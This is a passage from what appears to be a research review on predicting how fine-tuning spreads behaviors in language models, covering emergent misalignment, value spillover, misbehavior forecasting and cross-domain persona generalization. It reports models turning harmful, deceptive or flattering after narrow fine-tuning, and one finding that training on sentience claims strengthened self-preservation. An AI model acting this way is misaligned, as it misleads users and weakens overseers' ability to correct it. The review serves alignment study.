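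Suppose a rule that reads the full trace fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that this shorter rule must fail on at least one subproblem from its own training data when that subproblem appears alone. If it were right on all of them, it would itself be a fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem, so it couldn't be shorter than every such rule.

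This theorem indicates where to look for failures, but someone must first show that the shorter rule exists. Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the full-trace and recursive models, but not code lengths. They trained both models on traces of up to 595 tokens, and both were nearly always right on new traces of that size. On traces 25–50% longer, the full-trace model got 24.5% of answers right and the recursive model 99.3%. On traces more than five times as long, the full-trace model got 9.7% right, about the same as guessing a digit, and the recursive model got 76.4%.

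These results fit the theory, but length alone might explain much of the gap. The full-trace model had never trained on such late positions, while most of the recursive model's contexts were no longer than those it trained on. The recursive model's accuracy dropped most on the longest traces, where some of its contexts were longer than any in training.

### Distance from the training data

Most recent forecasting work on language models concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, can have the same effect. The training examples fit both a narrow habit (write insecure code) and a broad trait (be harmful) equally well, much as CoinRun's levels fitted two goals. It is difficult to predict how far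 the behavior will spread.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that emergent misalignment spreads most to prompts that the model represents similarly to its training data. They studied 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they averaged each model's internal activity on the training prompts and measured how far its activity on each of 822 prompts from real users was from that average. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

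The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the correlation for the same models was −0.07, so the pattern didn't arise just because distant prompts were harder to answer harmfully.

The −0.73 correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. The main results measure distance by the angle between two patterns of activity. With straight-line distance, the relationship reversed for one model, Gemma trained on insecure code, because the overall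 strength of its activity dominated the measurement.

Li and colleagues found that changing the format of the data while keeping its content the same cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as replies to people asking for help.

Distance no longer predicted harmfulness well when the researchers made small changes to the prompts. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answer a great deal, but distance correlated only weakly with the change (−0.06 to −0.12). It did little better with paraphrases. Li and colleagues then used regression to find the direction in the model's internal activity that best predicted harmfulness, which gave correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting that direction requires scores from a model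 that has already become misaligned, so it can't be used to predict misalignment before training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about the phenomenon itself in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained one 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

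Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found such turns, but the timing didn't match the changes in behavior. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but their evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of data. Together with the effect of format, this evidence suggests that a forecast based only on the content of the training examples would miss features that affect the model.

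### Which traits change together

Training a model to be more cooperative may also change its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for values in Claude's constitution in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, using two training methods. They then tested each trained model on 66 values in situations where two values conflict.

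To predict the side effects, the researchers gave the untrained model sample responses that support or oppose each value, and measured how its internal activity differed between the two. Training on one value tended to strengthen another more when the two values were more similar by this measure. The best methods based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so values with similar descriptions can have very different effects in training.

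No similarity measure could score above 0.89 here, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training are not. Even so, 0.45 is well below that limit. Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation. Models trained on sets of values that were more similar by this measure were more likely to recover and behave as intended (a correlation of 0.43).

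Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared a wider range of predictors. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of a single trait, such as narcissism or caution about harm, and measured how 23 other traits changed. They call these changes spillover. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the spillover after fine-tuning:

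| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Spillover in the other models after the same fine-tuning | 0.71 |
| Spillover when a prompt tells the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average change in the affected trait when training targets other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Change after fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
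| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect (training the second trait, measuring the first) | 0.18 |

The average change in the third row contains no information about the trait that training targeted. It reflects only that some traits change under almost any fine-tuning, yet it predicted spillover just as well as prompting the model to show the trait did. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, these general changes pointed strongly back toward the model as it was before its developers trained it as an assistant. Liu and colleagues compared five methods, but none is a baseline of this kind, so it's unclear how much their similarity measure would add to one.

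Some side effects would surprise most people. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim to be sentient strengthened self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Their examples also inevitably showed more than one trait each, so some of the side effects may come from the examples.

### Extrapolating from models already trained

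The best predictor in that table requires someone to have run the same fine-tuning on other models. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether past results can also help predict the effects of fine-tuning on new datasets. Its benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given misbehavior. The test questions paired the five most capable models with datasets that the forecaster hadn't seen.

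Their forecaster combines four numbers in a simple regression:

- how often the misbehavior appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward that misbehavior, as judged by a language model that samples and searches the examples
- how broadly the dataset pushes toward misbehavior of any kind
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way before fine-tuning

The standard score for such forecasts, AUROC, is the chance that a case where the misbehavior appeared is given a higher predicted risk than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the forecaster scored 0.80. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. Models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.45.

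The forecaster's probabilities were only moderately informative. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.134. The misbehavior appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would score about 0.172. The regression relied almost entirely on breadth, one of the two numbers drawn from the dataset, so the forecaster seems better at recognizing generally corrupting data than at predicting which misbehavior will follow.

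Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. Using the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset usually reduced misbehavior on those questions. The practical benefit is less certain, because in longer simulated conversations GPT-4.1 scored only slightly better with the filtered data than with the full data, and the difference was within the margin of error. All the fine-tuning used direct imitation on datasets of 1,000 examples, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning or much larger datasets.

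A different kind of extrapolation starts after training, when a developer has measured the model's behavior only on questions like the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others. The rates in two domains followed a simple relationship:

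$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that show the behavior, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.6, a rate of 50% in the training domain would correspond to 31% in the new one, and 84% would correspond to 54%.

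For each pair of domains, models of different families and sizes fell near the same line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 in the 14 main pairs. Those lines were fitted to all the models together. A stronger test of prediction is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth, which gave a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. Some models had slopes that differed from the rest. When the training data were about extreme sports and the new questions were medical, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

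The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behavior in the new domain follows the behavior in the training domain. Changing the weight decay or using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers more, by a median of 0.28 in the model where the researchers tested this. Once a model had learned the unsafe behavior well, training only those layers made the behavior spread less for a given rate in the training domain. It made little difference for flattery, which spread to new domains almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

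### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Forecast before training? | What it covers | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code lengths (Marty and colleagues) | A full list of features and several training runs for each | Yes | Which feature a classifier uses | Unknown or overlapping features |
| Distance from the training data (Li and colleagues) | Access to the model's internal activity | Mostly, but the choice of layer came later | Harmful answers | Paraphrases and added tokens |
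| Similarity of values (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activity and sample responses for each value | Yes | Values | Effects that differ by direction |
| Results from other models (Hunter and colleagues) | The same fine-tuning on other models | Yes, for the new model | Personality and safety traits | A change of training method |
| Learned forecaster (Chen and colleagues) | Outcomes of many earlier fine-tuning runs | Yes, for new models and new data | Known kinds of misbehavior | Possibly open-ended conversations |
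| Line between domains (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Rates in both domains for other models, and in one for the new model | No | Unsafe answers and flattery | Models with unusual slopes, or training only some layers |

The scores don't show which method is best. Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of prompts, while Hunter and colleagues correlated individual pairs of traits, which is harder. Chen and colleagues' score is for yes-or-no questions. A fair comparison would run all the methods on the same models and data.

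Chen and colleagues' method looks the most practical for a developer choosing a fine-tuning dataset, because it needs no access to the model's internal activity and they tested it on both new models and new data. But it can only forecast kinds of misbehavior that someone has already named and measured. A developer who can experiment on a similar model would probably do better to fine-tune that model first.

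These studies cover very different failures. Marty et al. and Yang et al. forecast mistakes in tasks where a test can show whether the answer is right. The other methods forecast behavior such as flattery or unsafe advice. Such behavior is closer to goals, but a tendency to pick a bad answer to a short question differs from competently pursuing the wrong goal over a long task. None of the studies tested whether that kind of goal misgeneralization can be forecast in a language model.

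### Compression or similarity

No result here clearly favors a compression account over a similarity account, partly because the two overlap. If a model represents two situations in nearly the same way, a change in behavior that covers both should take few extra bits to describe, and an exception for one should take more. A short distance between the representations may therefore be a rough sign that the change takes few extra bits, and both accounts would predict Li and colleagues' main result. Both could also explain why sets of similar values were more robust, since six similar values may take fewer bits to encode together.

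Hunter and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast spillover under different assumptions. One was that training picks the simplest feature that fits the examples, such as their tone or format. Another was that spillover depends on how closely two traits line up in the model's internal activity. Correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35 across versions, and no theory did clearly better than giving Claude no theory. But Claude had no measurements of code length or internal activity, so this tested how well it could reason from each theory, not how accurate the theories are.

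In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, changing weight decay or the limit on the number of trainable weights did not change the slope much. This is evidence against a strong role for those constraints in controlling how broadly a behavior spreads during fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about description length, which the researchers didn't measure. The effect of training different layers is also hard to explain with the simplest similarity account, because the distance between two domains in the original model doesn't depend on which layers are trained afterward.

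Changing the training data could distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice and adds some good advice on other subjects. The narrow habit (give bad medical advice) fits all the examples, while the broad trait (give bad advice) gets the added ones wrong. The developer could estimate how many more bits the narrow habit takes to learn by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each behavior. If it takes 300 more, and each added example takes 3 extra bits to encode under the broad trait, the model should switch to the narrow habit after about 100 added examples, whereas distance from the bad medical advice doesn't predict any particular number.

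Mukherjee and colleagues varied their dataset sizes, and the results stayed close to the same lines. But no examples in their training data distinguished the broad trait from the narrow habit, so more of that data would not have led even an ideal compressor to switch from one to the other.
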